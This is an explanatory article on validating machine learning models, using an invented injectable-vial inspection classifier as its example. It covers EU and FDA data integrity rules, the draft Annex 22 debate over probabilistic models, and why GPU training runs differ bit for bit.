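# Validating machine learning training that does not repeat exactly, under pharmaceutical data integrity rules

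## What the rules ask for and how a model is trained

Drug manufacturers use computers to run equipment, record test results and help decide which batches go to patients. Regulators expect a manufacturer to gather documented evidence that such a system is fit for its intended use before relying on it, and to make sure afterwards that the evidence stays true. The industry calls this work computerised system validation, and it developed around software that people write line by line. Engineers instead make a machine learning model by running a program that adjusts millions of numbers until the model's answers fit a large set of examples. Two runs on the same examples can produce different numbers, and so two models that disagree about some cases. A manufacturer that wants to use one of these models has to be clear about exactly what it has validated.

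The firm and figures in this example are invented. The firm fills vials with an injectable drug on two filling lines, and human inspectors look at every filled vial and remove the bad ones. The firm tested its inspectors by mixing in vials with known faults, and found that they miss 2% of critical defects, which are faults that could harm a patient, such as a crack that lets in microbes. It wants to replace the inspectors with a camera and a classifier, a model that sorts each image into "accept" or "reject". Its engineers download an image model that another organisation trained on everyday photographs, and fine-tune it (train it further) on 200,000 labelled images of vials from the two lines.

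### Computerised system validation

The rules that apply here belong to a family known as GxP, where GP stands for "good practice" and the x for the activity. GMP governs manufacturing, GLP laboratory studies and GCP clinical trials. The vial classifier and the equipment around it fall under GMP. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the EU's GMP text on computers, defines a computerised system as software and hardware that together perform some function. EU inspectors drafted a revision in 2025 with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates align their rules. That draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, widens the definition to include the trained people who operate the system. So the firm has to validate the model together with the camera, the lamp, the arm that pushes rejected vials off the line and the operators' procedures.

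The firm first writes user requirements, which state what it needs the system to do. For the vials, these might include catching critical defects at least as well as the inspectors do, keeping up with the line, and recording every decision. The firm then does a risk assessment. It tests hardest for missed cracks because they can hurt a patient, whereas rejecting a good vial wastes only that vial. Under the 2011 annex, a firm should be able to justify the extent of its validation and its acceptance criteria from the risk assessment.

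The firm then checks the system itself. Qualification establishes that the right parts are in place and work, such as the specified camera at the specified distance, the approved software version and a calibrated light source. Practitioners usually divide it into installation, operational and performance qualification. The firm then tests the system against each requirement, following scripts and pass marks it approved in advance. The current annex specifically mentions testing parameter limits, data limits and error handling. The PIC/S draft is stricter about documentation, since a test that cannot be traced to a requirement or specification would not count towards validation. The draft would also let a firm put a system into use with some criteria unmet, provided it documents why the gap will not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity.

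The general standard behind these rules, set out at the start of the European Commission's 2011 annex, is that a firm replacing a manual task with a computer should see "no resultant decrease" in product quality, process control or quality assurance. The vial firm's classifier therefore has to match or beat the inspectors' 2%.

After release, the firm has to keep the system in a *validated state*, meaning that the evidence gathered at validation still applies to the running system. Change control is the main tool for this. When someone proposes a change, a competent person judges whether it could affect the evidence, and the firm repeats as much testing as that judgment warrants. Periodic review is meant to catch what change control misses. Under the draft annex, reviewers would look at the combined effect of many small changes and search for undocumented ones.

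These procedures work well for a change such as a new lamp on line 2, but retraining is harder to handle. If the engineers add 10,000 images and train again, every parameter in the model may change, and the old test results describe a model that the firm no longer runs. The same would be true if they retrained on the same images using a system that does not repeat exactly. When programmers rebuild ordinary software from unchanged source code, they can normally expect it to behave as before, and much validation practice relies on that unstated expectation.

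### Where the duties are written down

In the United States, the duties are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is binding law and is kept up to date online as the eCFR. Parts 210 and 211 cover current good manufacturing practice. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, treats them in its data integrity guidance as minimum requirements for assuring a drug's safety, identity, strength, quality and purity. The eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* (1978) covers computers. A manufacturer may use a computer in making a drug if it checks the equipment routinely under a written program, allows only authorised people to change production records, and checks inputs and outputs for accuracy. How much checking it must do depends on the complexity and reliability of the system. The FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.400 Computerized Drug Processing; Input/Output Checking*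 (1987) addresses manufacturers' questions about how far that duty went. The same question arises with a classifier, because nobody can check its output by repeating a simple calculation.

In the same title, the eCFR's *Part 11* (1997) covers electronic records and signatures. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules, such as Part 211, already require, and sets the conditions under which the agency will trust them as it trusts paper. A firm must validate its systems for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance". It must also keep an audit trail, which is a secure, time-stamped record, made by the system itself, of who created, changed or deleted what and when. Later entries may not hide earlier ones. Signatures must stay linked to their records so that nobody can move or copy them to other records.

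The European texts are part of EudraLex Volume 4, the EU's GMP guide. Chapter 4 covers documentation in general and Annex 11 covers computerised systems. Both came into operation in their present form on 30 June 2011, in response to the growing use of electronic documents, according to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *New Annex 11* (2011). Annex 11 is formally guidance on how to interpret an EU directive, so it uses "should" where Part 11 uses "shall", but in practice inspectors check firms against it. The 2011 wording on audit trails is softer than Part 11's, since a firm should only *consider* building one in, based on risk. The 2025 draft would close most of that gap by requiring the system to log every manual interaction wherever users can alter data or settings, with the reason for each changed value.

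The drafts are close to final, but not all of them were finished by late 2026. GMP Publishing's *EMA* reports that the European inspectors' work plan targets the last quarter of 2026 for Chapter 4, Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Until the revised texts take effect, the vial firm must follow the 2011 versions.

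None of these texts is a manual, and most firms take their method from GAMP 5, a guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry body. It has no legal force, but the software vendor Scilife reasonably lists it among the sources firms should rely on until Annex 22 arrives. GAMP 5 is best known for the V-model, a diagram with specifications down one arm and the corresponding tests up the other, and for classifying software by how far it departs from a standard product. A firm tests a package less if it uses it as sold than if it has configured it, and tests custom code most of all. The vial classifier does not fit neatly into any of these categories because the camera software is off the shelf, the training code is the firm's own, and the downloaded network is a standard product that the firm then alters throughout.

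### ALCOA and its extensions

Validation concerns the system, and a second test, ALCOA, covers the records people make with it and about it. ALCOA stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate.

Woollen (2010), in *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, recalls coining the acronym at the FDA in the early 1990s as a memory aid for giving talks, helped by Alcoa being the name of a well-known aluminium company. When a slide ran short of space, Woollen put only the acronym on it as a private reminder, and a listener asked what it meant. After enough such explanations, the quality profession adopted it. Woollen claims no credit for the ideas behind the letters, which come from older FDA rules, above all the good laboratory practice regulations of 1978. One paragraph of those regulations already required people to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink",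 and to date and sign each entry.

The FDA later adopted the acronym in its own guidance. *Data Integrity and the FDA* (2020), a slide deck from the Association of Food and Drug Officials, quotes the agency's 2016 draft, which defines data integrity as completeness, consistency and accuracy and uses the five ALCOA words to explain what those three require. The American definition therefore included completeness and consistency, even though neither had a letter in the acronym.

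In Europe they were added to the list explicitly, in documents about clinical trials rather than manufacturing. The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium, a standards body, published requirements in 2006 that added "complete" and "consistent" to the original five. In 2010, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) built on those requirements in their *Reflection paper on expectations for electronic source data*, which added "enduring" and "available when needed". People now call these nine attributes ALCOA+. The paper's replacement, the EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), added "traceable" and used the name ALCOA++ for all ten.

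In that guideline, a record is attributable if a reader can tell which person or system produced it, and legible if people can read it in its original context and any compression or coding is fully reversible. It is contemporaneous if it was made at the time of the event, original if it is the first capture or a certified copy, and accurate if it represents the observation faithfully. It is complete if it includes the context a reader needs to reconstruct what happened, and consistent if it follows the same definitions throughout and does not contradict itself. It is enduring if it stays intact for as long as the law requires, and available if a reviewer can get it on demand. It is traceable if every change is visible, is explained where necessary, and leaves the earlier entry readable.

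The draft Annex 11 uses the term ALCOA+ and the draft Chapter 4 uses ALCOA++, according to GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates*, but the choice of term matters little. The PIC/S glossary treats the four attributes added by ALCOA+ as implicit in the original five, and a firm with a proper audit trail already meets most of the "traceable" requirement added by ALCOA++.

### How a training run works

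A neural network like the one the vial firm downloads is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. We assume it has 25 million of them, an ordinary size for an image model. The model takes an image as pixel values and produces a score between 0 and 1, which the firm reads as an estimate of how likely the vial is to be defective. If the score passes a threshold, the arm rejects the vial. Training is the search for parameter values that produce good scores. The training pipeline is everything involved in that search, including data preparation, code, settings, software libraries, hardware and the people who run them.

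The training data are the 200,000 images, each labelled "good" or "defective" by an inspector. The labels are human judgements, so some will be wrong. This matters because the training program has no other information about what counts as a defect.

The engineers first divide the images, say 160,000 for training and 20,000 for each of two other sets. They then replace the last layer of the downloaded network, which sorted photographs into everyday categories, with a new one that has two possible answers. The program sets the new layer's starting values using a long sequence of numbers that looks random. A generator computes this sequence from a single number, the *random seed*, and the same seed gives the same sequence. The program also uses the sequence for other steps, such as shuffling the images and flipping or brightening some of them for variety.

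Next the program works through the shuffled images in small groups called batches. With 64 images to a batch, 160,000 images make 2,500 batches. For each batch it computes the scores and compares them with the labels by means of a *loss*, a number that grows as the answers get worse. A common choice for a defective vial is the negative natural logarithm of the score. A score of 0.9 then gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1, a confident mistake, gives about 2.30. The program averages the loss over the batch and works out, for every parameter, how the average would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Then it moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

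*new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient*

The learning rate is a small number that the engineers choose. If it is 0.001 and the slope for some parameter is 0.5, that parameter drops by 0.0005. This is the simplest form of the rule, and most programs add refinements such as averaging recent gradients.

One gradient update changes the parameters very little, but ten passes through the training images make 25,000 updates. Each update starts from the result of the one before, so a tiny difference at update 12 still affects the calculation at update 25,000 and may have grown considerably by then. During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current parameters, ideally with whatever else is needed to resume the run. At the end, the engineers pick a checkpoint, usually the last, and fix its values as the final parameters. If these no longer change in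 use, the model is called frozen.

### Two meanings of "validation"

The two sets of 20,000 images are used for different purposes. Machine learning engineers use one, confusingly called the validation set, during development to compare settings, choose among checkpoints and set the threshold. They keep the other, the test set, out of all those choices and use it to estimate how well the finished model performs.

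To a pharmaceutical quality department, validation means proof of fitness for use. In § 211.68, "validation data" refers to evidence that a computer program does its calculations properly. An engineer's validation set cannot supply proof of fitness, because engineers use it to choose a model. Suppose they save ten checkpoints and keep the one that misses the fewest defects on the validation set. Part of its lead will be luck on those particular images, so its score there will tend to overstate how well it finds defects in new ones. The evidence in a validation report should come from the test set and from tests of the whole system on the line.

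The glossary in PIC/S's *Annex 22* adds "(in AI)" after "validation dataset" to avoid confusion with validation as a regulated activity. A firm can make a similar distinction in its documents by always using "validation dataset" for the images and plain "validation" for the regulated activity. Inspectors and the firm's own staff are then less likely to mistake "validation accuracy 99%" in a training log for a claim about fitness.

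### Four kinds of sameness

People who argue about whether machine learning is "reproducible" or "deterministic" often mean different things by those words, which can refer to at least four properties.

| Property | What someone does again | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic output | Gives the finished model the same input | The output |
| Repeatable training | Reruns training on the same machine set-up | Every parameter, bit for bit |
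| Bitwise reproducible training | Reruns training on different hardware | Every parameter, bit for bit |
| Statistically reproducible training | Reruns training and gets different parameters | Performance, within limits set in advance |

Deterministic output is a property of a finished model, and the other three are properties of the process that makes models. The frozen vial classifier is a file of 25 million fixed numbers and a fixed calculation. On a properly controlled system, it gives the same image the same score every time, even if the engineers could never produce the same 25 million numbers again. A perfectly repeatable training run can also yield a model with a random step in its calculation, whose answers vary from one use to the next.

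Fixing the seed is the usual first step towards repeatable training. It keeps the starting values and the shuffling the same, but does not control everything that happens inside the hardware. For instance, the order in which a processor adds up a long column of numbers can alter the last digits of the total. Training may therefore produce different parameters even when the seed, data, code and machine are unchanged, although people often assume that fixing the seed is enough.

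Training that repeats bit for bit can still produce models of different quality when the seed changes. Suppose the vial firm's training repeats exactly, so that seed 7 always gives a model that misses 1.6% of critical defects and seed 8 always gives one that misses 2.4%. The first model does better than the inspectors and the second does worse, although only the seed differs. If the firm has set 2% as its limit, the process is not statistically reproducible across seeds. A firm that reports only the run with seed 7 has shown that it can reproduce one particular model, but not that its training process reliably produces good ones.

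A second firm might have the opposite pattern, with no two runs alike but every model missing between 1.5% and 1.8% of vials with critical defects. Most quality managers would rightly prefer this process, but it has two drawbacks. Nobody can confirm where a model came from by training again and comparing files, because the files will differ even if everyone has been honest. Models with equal miss rates can also behave differently, since two models might each miss a different set of 16 vials out of the same 1,000 with critical defects.

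The properties are easy to confuse. Draft Annex 22 covers models with "a deterministic output", meaning models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. The frozen classifier qualifies however it was trained, but a quality manager may read the phrase as requiring training to repeat. "Consistent intended performance" in Part 11 is about how a system works in use. A data scientist asked about it may point to a fixed seed, which does not answer the question.

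Neither Part 11 nor the 2011 Annex 11 requires anyone to be able to make the same software twice. The closest idea in these rules is reconstruction. The PIC/S draft and the EMA guideline both describe an audit trail as a record that lets people reconstruct the events by which someone created, modified or deleted an electronic record. An inspector can do that for a training run by reading who started it, which data, code and settings it used, and what it produced, whether or not a repeat run would give the same 25 million numbers.

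## Deciding how much sameness the use requires

The vial firm would waste effort by demanding all four kinds of sameness for every model, because making training repeat bit for bit does nothing by itself to keep a cracked vial from a patient. Before training starts, the firm should write down what the model will do and what happens when it is wrong, and then work out which kind of sameness that use needs. Otherwise its engineers will be tempted to decide that whatever sameness their pipeline delivers is enough.

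Under the PIC/S text of draft Annex 22, the proposed EU annex on AI, a firm's description of a model's intended use covers the task in detail, the full range of inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, and its limitations and likely sources of error or bias. A person who knows the manufacturing process is responsible for the description, and the firm approves it before acceptance testing begins. Where it makes sense, the firm divides the inputs into subgroups, for instance by production line or type of defect.

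For the vials, the description might begin: "The model sorts images of filled 10 ml clear glass vials from lines 1 and 2 into accept or reject. No person looks at accepted vials." It would then list things that could cause the model to make errors, such as air bubbles that look like particles, or condensation on a cold vial. Under the FDA's method below, the lack of human review of accepted vials affects the risk most.

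### What draft Annex 22 allows

The draft supplements Annex 11. It covers models that learned their task from data and that a firm uses in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The vial classifier is such a model.

For critical applications, the draft covers only static (frozen) models with deterministic output. It states that dynamic models, which go on learning during use, and probabilistic models, which may give different answers to the same input, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". This wording is close to a ban, and it also applies to generative AI and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. A firm may use generative models for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

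The classifier can have "deterministic output" in the draft's sense and still accept a vial on one pass and reject it on the next. Its input is an image of the vial, and the two images will differ because the vial will have turned a little and its bubbles will have moved. To find out how consistently the classifier treats the same vial, a firm has to send a set of vials down the line several times and count the changed verdicts.

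The exclusion of LLMs is also broader than the two properties justify. The draft introduces it with the words "Following the above", presenting it as a consequence of the rules on static models and deterministic output. However, an LLM can have frozen parameters, and its operator can set it to always choose the likeliest next word instead of picking at random. The draft would exclude such a model by name, even though it could in principle give the same output every time on a well-controlled system.

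All these restrictions concern the finished model. The draft does not require a firm to be able to train the same model twice, on the same machine or on another. Under the draft, data scientists, process experts and quality staff should work closely together while they choose and train the model. The firm should hold and review the training documentation even if a supplier did the work, and people who have seen the test data should stay out of training.

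The final annex may include more about training. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors working group, discussed the consultation in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). When the interviewer noted that most comments sought a dedicated section on training data and bias, Cuddy replied that firms want guidance on showing that their training data are representative and properly controlled. He said the drafters were considering how to respond, but he did not mention repeating a training run.

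### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) begins with the decision a model supports and does not exclude any type of model. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The decisions it covers include those a manufacturer makes to comply with GMP, so the vial classifier falls within it. It does not cover drug discovery or internal uses, such as allocating staff, that do not affect patients or product quality. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft.

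The FDA avoids speaking of a validated model. Its term is credibility, which means trust, based on evidence, in how a model performs in a particular context of use. A firm establishes credibility in seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will help answer. For the vials, this could be "Does this vial have a critical defect?"
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's role and whatever other evidence will help answer the question.
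3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, with effort in proportion to that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

Step 3 requires the most judgement. *Model risk* combines two separate ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, given the severity and probability of the harm. The firm rates consequence without regard to how it uses the model, so its safeguards count only towards influence and cannot make a dangerous decision look harmless.

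The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a model alone decides which volunteers in a drug trial may go home after a dose that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, which is close to our case, a model checks images of every vial of an injectable drug for the correct fill volume. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to a medication error. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

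Having an inspector examine a sample of the accepted vials would help the vial firm much less with cracks than with a faulty pump. A faulty pump is likely to affect many vials, so a sample has a good chance of revealing it, but cracks can be rare and isolated. If one accepted vial in 10,000 had a crack, a sample of 200 would include a cracked vial only about 2% of the time. Acceptance would still depend almost entirely on the model, so the model's risk would stay high. Having inspectors re-examine the rejected vials would not lower this risk either, since the dangerous mistakes are among the vials the model accepted.

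In step 4, the FDA sets out what it may want to know about training. A firm describes the learning method, the settings (such as the loss function and learning rate), the measures of performance and what it did to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The firm gives confidence intervals for all performance estimates. If it started from a model that someone else had trained, it specifies the data used for that training and how the model was developed or obtained. It also explains how it controlled the quality of its software and tracked version changes. It describes the training data, including how it collected and labelled them and why they suit the use. The FDA may request very little of this for some low-risk models, and all of it and more for high-risk ones.

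That list does not include random seeds, hardware or repeat runs. The FDA does suggest, in its discussion of evaluation, that "repeatability and/or reproducibility studies" may help to quantify the uncertainty in a model's outputs. A firm could reasonably include repeated training in such a study and report how much the miss rate varied between runs, but the guidance does not require it to.

Under Step 7, a firm whose evidence falls short can test more rigorously, add training data, introduce other controls, change the type of model or give up the proposed use. It can also bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model. For the vial firm, that might mean keeping inspectors on the line to look at every vial, at least for the first year.

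### Computer software assurance and the joint principles

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is final guidance on validating the software that manufacturers use in producing medical devices. The FDA's device and biologics centres prepared it, with advice from its drugs centre. The agency first finalised the guidance in September 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026, the day after a revised quality rule for medical devices took effect. It does not apply to a firm that makes an injectable drug, and it changes nothing in Part 211 or Part 11. A company that makes both drugs and devices could use it for the devices.

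For device makers, it replaces the part of an older FDA guidance that covered production software, and lets them match their effort more closely to the risk. They can rely more on suppliers' validation work and on unscripted testing, in which testers explore the software without following written steps. Software poses a "high process risk" if its failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. One FDA example is a system that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is not high if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but it is high if the system also does that check.

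A drug maker can borrow this reasoning for its own risk assessment, though it should not cite the guidance as its authority. The vial firm would gain little from it, because the FDA's list of typical high-risk functions includes inspecting a product, or deciding whether it is acceptable, with little or no human review.

The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), developed jointly with the FDA, sets out ten short, non-binding principles that cover drug manufacturing. Under these principles, firms should validate AI in proportion to its context of use and model risk, and assess the whole system, including how people work with it. They should also document where their data came from and how they processed them, in a way that others can trace and verify. None of the principles requires deterministic output or rules out a type of model. The EMA has therefore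 endorsed the FDA's approach, based on context and risk, while its inspectors' draft annex still sorts models by whether their outputs can vary.

### The dispute over models whose answers vary

The draft annex gives no reason for requiring deterministic output, but an argument for it starts from what validation is meant to establish. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes the validated state as a claim about continuity, in which tomorrow's system must be connected closely enough to the one that people tested. Identical output is the closest possible connection. If the frozen classifier rejects an image during testing, it will reject that image every time, whereas a single rejection by a probabilistic model shows only what happened once. Even 300 correct answers in a row would not rule out a 1% failure rate, because a model with that failure rate would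 produce such a run about one time in 20.

Drapeau takes the opposite view. Drug makers already validate methods whose results vary, such as potency assays that measure a drug's strength by its effect on living cells. They measure how much the results vary, set limits and keep monitoring. People vary even more, and GMP deals with this through training, procedures, regular checks and a named person responsible for each decision. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* applies the same argument to probabilistic AI, using the example of visual inspection, which is the job the vial firm wants to automate. The firm has relied for years on inspectors who miss 2% of critical defects and would probably not miss the same ones if they looked again.

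Drapeau's side has the better argument on the narrow question of whether a varying system can be validated. The firm will never see its test images again on the line, so it needs to know the miss rate on new vials. It has to estimate that rate from a sample whether or not the model is deterministic. The estimate stays useful as long as neither the model nor the vials change in an important way. A model with a random step can meet that condition if the pattern of its answers stays the same, while even a deterministic model can fail it if the vials change.

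Deterministic output still has a practical advantage. Suppose a hospital reports a cracked vial and the firm has kept the vial's image. The firm can run the image through the frozen model again and get the score that led it to accept the vial. A probabilistic model might reject the vial on the second run, and the investigators would have to rely entirely on what the system logged at the time. An image classifier can usually provide deterministic output with little extra effort, so the vial firm has no good reason to do without it.

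LLMs are a harder case, and Drapeau thinks they have bigger problems than varying answers. A firm that buys access to an LLM usually cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data. The model's explanation of an answer is itself generated text and may not reflect how the model reached that answer. The probabilities the model assigns to words do not measure whether its statements are true. The supplier may also change the model without the firm noticing. These problems would remain even if the model gave the same answer every time, so requiring deterministic output is a poor way to deal with them.

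Drapeau proposes testing the person and the model together instead. Manufacturers already do something similar in aseptic process simulations, where operators carry out a sterile filling process with a microbial growth medium in place of the drug. This tests the room, the equipment and the operators together. Similarly, a firm could qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for one defined task, and reassess when the person, version or task changes.

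He admits that this plan has a weakness, because a reviewer sees only the finished text, which may sound just as confident when it is wrong, and people tend to trust automated output too readily. This seriously weakens the comparison with human variation, since GMP can tolerate variable operators partly because other people know what their mistakes look like. A firm would have to show that its reviewers can catch the model's typical errors, such as an invented reference, under normal time pressure. The firm remains responsible either way. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

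### The consultation and what followed

The European Commission opened its consultation on 7 July 2025 (RAPS, *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*) and closed it that October. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026) notes of a meeting with industry. GMP Publishing reports that a leading theme was that the annex should consider how critical the use is and not prohibit whole technologies such as LLMs. In the May 2026 Bioprocess Online interview, Cuddy said the drafters had to decide whether the text could shift from distinguishing deterministic and probabilistic models to considering a model's impact on patients and products.

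To help them decide, the EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event lists the questions it put to the experts, under six topics. The EMA asked how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models and what validating an adaptive one would involve. It also asked about guardrails, which are controls placed around a model to block or catch bad output: how reliably they stop false statements, what evidence would justify trusting them, and how they could stay effective when the model changes. Other questions were how much human oversight would still be needed and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards. The last topic included auditing suppliers when the model runs in the cloud. None of the questions were about the ability to repeat a training run.

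The workshop's first day was public, and on the second the drafters met in private to review what they had heard. The EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry bodies, including three to EFPIA, the European drug makers' federation. The drafters may therefore have heard a fuller case for loosening the restriction than for keeping it. Drapeau thinks the workshop shows that regulators are reconsidering their position, but he says this is his own reading.

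The EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, but none seems to have been published. The final annex has not appeared either. A Pharmaceutical Online newsletter of 17 November 2026 still called it a draft, only weeks before the inspectors' end-of-year target. The vial firm can go ahead now, because its frozen classifier fits the draft and a more permissive final text would be unlikely to exclude it. A firm that hopes to use an LLM for a critical decision depends much more on the final text, and for now it should plan for European inspectors to object.

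### Matching the use to the kind of sameness

The table below applies all this to the vial firm, with some other uses it might consider. The risk ratings follow the FDA's method.

| Use | Risk | Sameness required | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier accepts or rejects vials, and nobody looks at the accepted ones | High | Deterministic output | The firm tests one frozen model and runs that same model |
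| The classifier works alongside inspectors who examine every vial | Medium | Deterministic output | The inspectors reduce the model's influence, but the use is still critical under draft Annex 22 |
| The firm retrains the classifier and wants to test each new version less than the first | High | Deterministic output and statistically reproducible training | The firm is relying on its training process to keep producing good models |
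| A contractor trains the classifier, and the firm wants to check the contractor's account by training again and comparing files | High | Deterministic output, with repeatable training on the contractor's set-up or bitwise reproducible training on the firm's own | If honest reruns give different files, a mismatch proves nothing |
| A model sorts rejected vials by type of fault to help maintenance staff | Low | None, if average performance is good enough | The firm destroys these vials whatever the model decides |
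| An LLM summarises old deviation reports, and a qualified person checks each summary against the originals | Low | None | The person is responsible for the content and can correct it |

The second row depends on the inspectors working independently. If they see the model's verdict before deciding, they may agree with it too readily, giving it more influence than the firm thinks. The last row depends on the task staying narrow. As Drapeau points out, a model's ability to find and summarise old deviation reports is not evidence that it can work out what caused a deviation. If the firm began using the LLM for that, it would have to assess the risk again, and the use might well become critical.

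For its main use, the firm needs only the first row. It can write this into its user requirements: "The released model must give the same score whenever it receives the same stored image on the approved inspection computers. Training does not have to reproduce the model's parameters. Any model from another training run counts as a new model, even if the data and settings are unchanged, and must be tested and approved before use on the line."

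## Why two training runs differ and what it costs to make them identical

The vial firm does not need repeatable training for its main use, but would still benefit from it. Repeatability would make a contractor's account easier to check and help the firm spot faults in its own pipeline, because a fault would cause a difference between two runs that should match. The cost depends on why training runs differ, and the main reason is rounding.

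### Rounding and the order of addition

Training programs usually store numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but just above that it can hold only even numbers. The number 16,777,217 falls halfway between two numbers the format can hold, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216. The result of adding 1 twice therefore depends on the grouping:

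*(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216*

*16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218*

In the first line, rounding removes each 1 as soon as it is added. In the second, the two 1s are added together first, and the format can represent the result of adding 2. Neither calculation contains a programming error.

Numbers in training are rarely this large, but the same thing happens at every scale, because the effect depends on how big one number is compared with the other. Training also involves a great many additions. To compute the gradient for one parameter of the vial classifier, the program may add contributions from 64 images and thousands of positions within each image.

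Firms usually train on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do thousands of small calculations at once. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of addition affects the exact bits a GPU calculation returns more than anything else does. If the order never changed, the rounding errors would be the same every time and the run would repeat.

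### What changes the order

On a single machine, the most common cause of differences between runs is atomic addition. When many GPU threads (small streams of calculation) add to one total, each adds its share as soon as it is ready, and the hardware ensures that no share is lost. The order of the additions therefore varies from run to run. Suppose three threads hold 16,777,216, 1 and 1. If the large number is added first, the total is 16,777,216, and if it is added last, the total is 16,777,218. *mlf-core* (2021), which presents a framework for deterministic machine learning, explains that machine learning libraries used atomic operations because they made training fastest. The fix is to give each group of threads its own subtotal and then add the subtotals in a fixed order, which takes more memory and sometimes more time.

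Automatic kernel selection is harder to notice. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Libraries contain several kernels for the same operation, which divide up the sums differently. Some software times these kernels when a run starts and keeps the fastest, which is called autotuning. Small differences in timing can then change which kernel is used and so change the last digits of the results. *mlf-core* warns that the autotuner in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks, can pick either a deterministic or a non-deterministic kernel, so a run may seem repeatable only because the autotuner happened to pick a deterministic one.

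The remedy is to turn autotuning off and fix the versions of every library and the GPU driver. Yang and colleagues explain that some software leaves the driver to produce the final machine code when the program loads, so a driver update can change the bits even if the program hasn't changed. A routine driver update by the vial firm's IT department is therefore a change to the training pipeline.

Using more GPUs changes how the sums are grouped. One GPU can add up the gradients from all 64 images in a batch, whereas four GPUs would each add up 16 and then combine the four subtotals. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a language model by dividing its calculations among four GPUs instead of two. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave the same bits, but moving to four changed both the model's predictions and its training loss. The move changed 18 times as many predicted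 words or word fragments when numbers were stored in 4 bits as when they were stored in 16. The simplest remedy is to always use the same number of GPUs and divide the work among them in the same way.

The same problem can affect a finished model, which matters for the vial firm's requirement for deterministic output. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six models that generate images from text. Repeating a run under identical conditions always produced the same image, but in most configurations an image came out differently when the model generated it alongside others instead of alone, even with the same seed. Changing the type of GPU had an effect of similar size. A classifier that scores one image does far less calculation than these generators, so the effect on it should be smaller, but a vial's score could still cross the threshold if it was already very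 close. The firm should therefore fix the type of GPU in its inspection computers and the number of images they process at a time.

### Differences that do not come from the order

Two machines that add in the same order may still do the arithmetic differently. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) had to handle these differences to build a language model whose training other people can check on different hardware. As a result, training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long.

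Many calculations multiply two numbers and add a third. Hardware can do this with one *fused multiply-add* instruction, which rounds once, or with separate multiply and add instructions, which round twice. For example, the exact product of 1.23 and 4.56 is 5.6088, so subtracting 5.60 and then rounding to three significant digits gives 0.0088. If the machine first rounds the product to 5.61, it gets 0.01. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, use fusion where it suits the hardware, so the same source code can give either answer. Donaghy and colleagues prevent fusion everywhere.

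Subnormal numbers are values so close to zero that the format has to store them with reduced precision. In 32-bit arithmetic they lie below about 10⁻³⁸. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. Donaghy and colleagues cannot make Apple's GPUs keep subnormal numbers, so they make all the hardware replace them with zero. As a general rule, they adopt the behaviour of the least capable machine.

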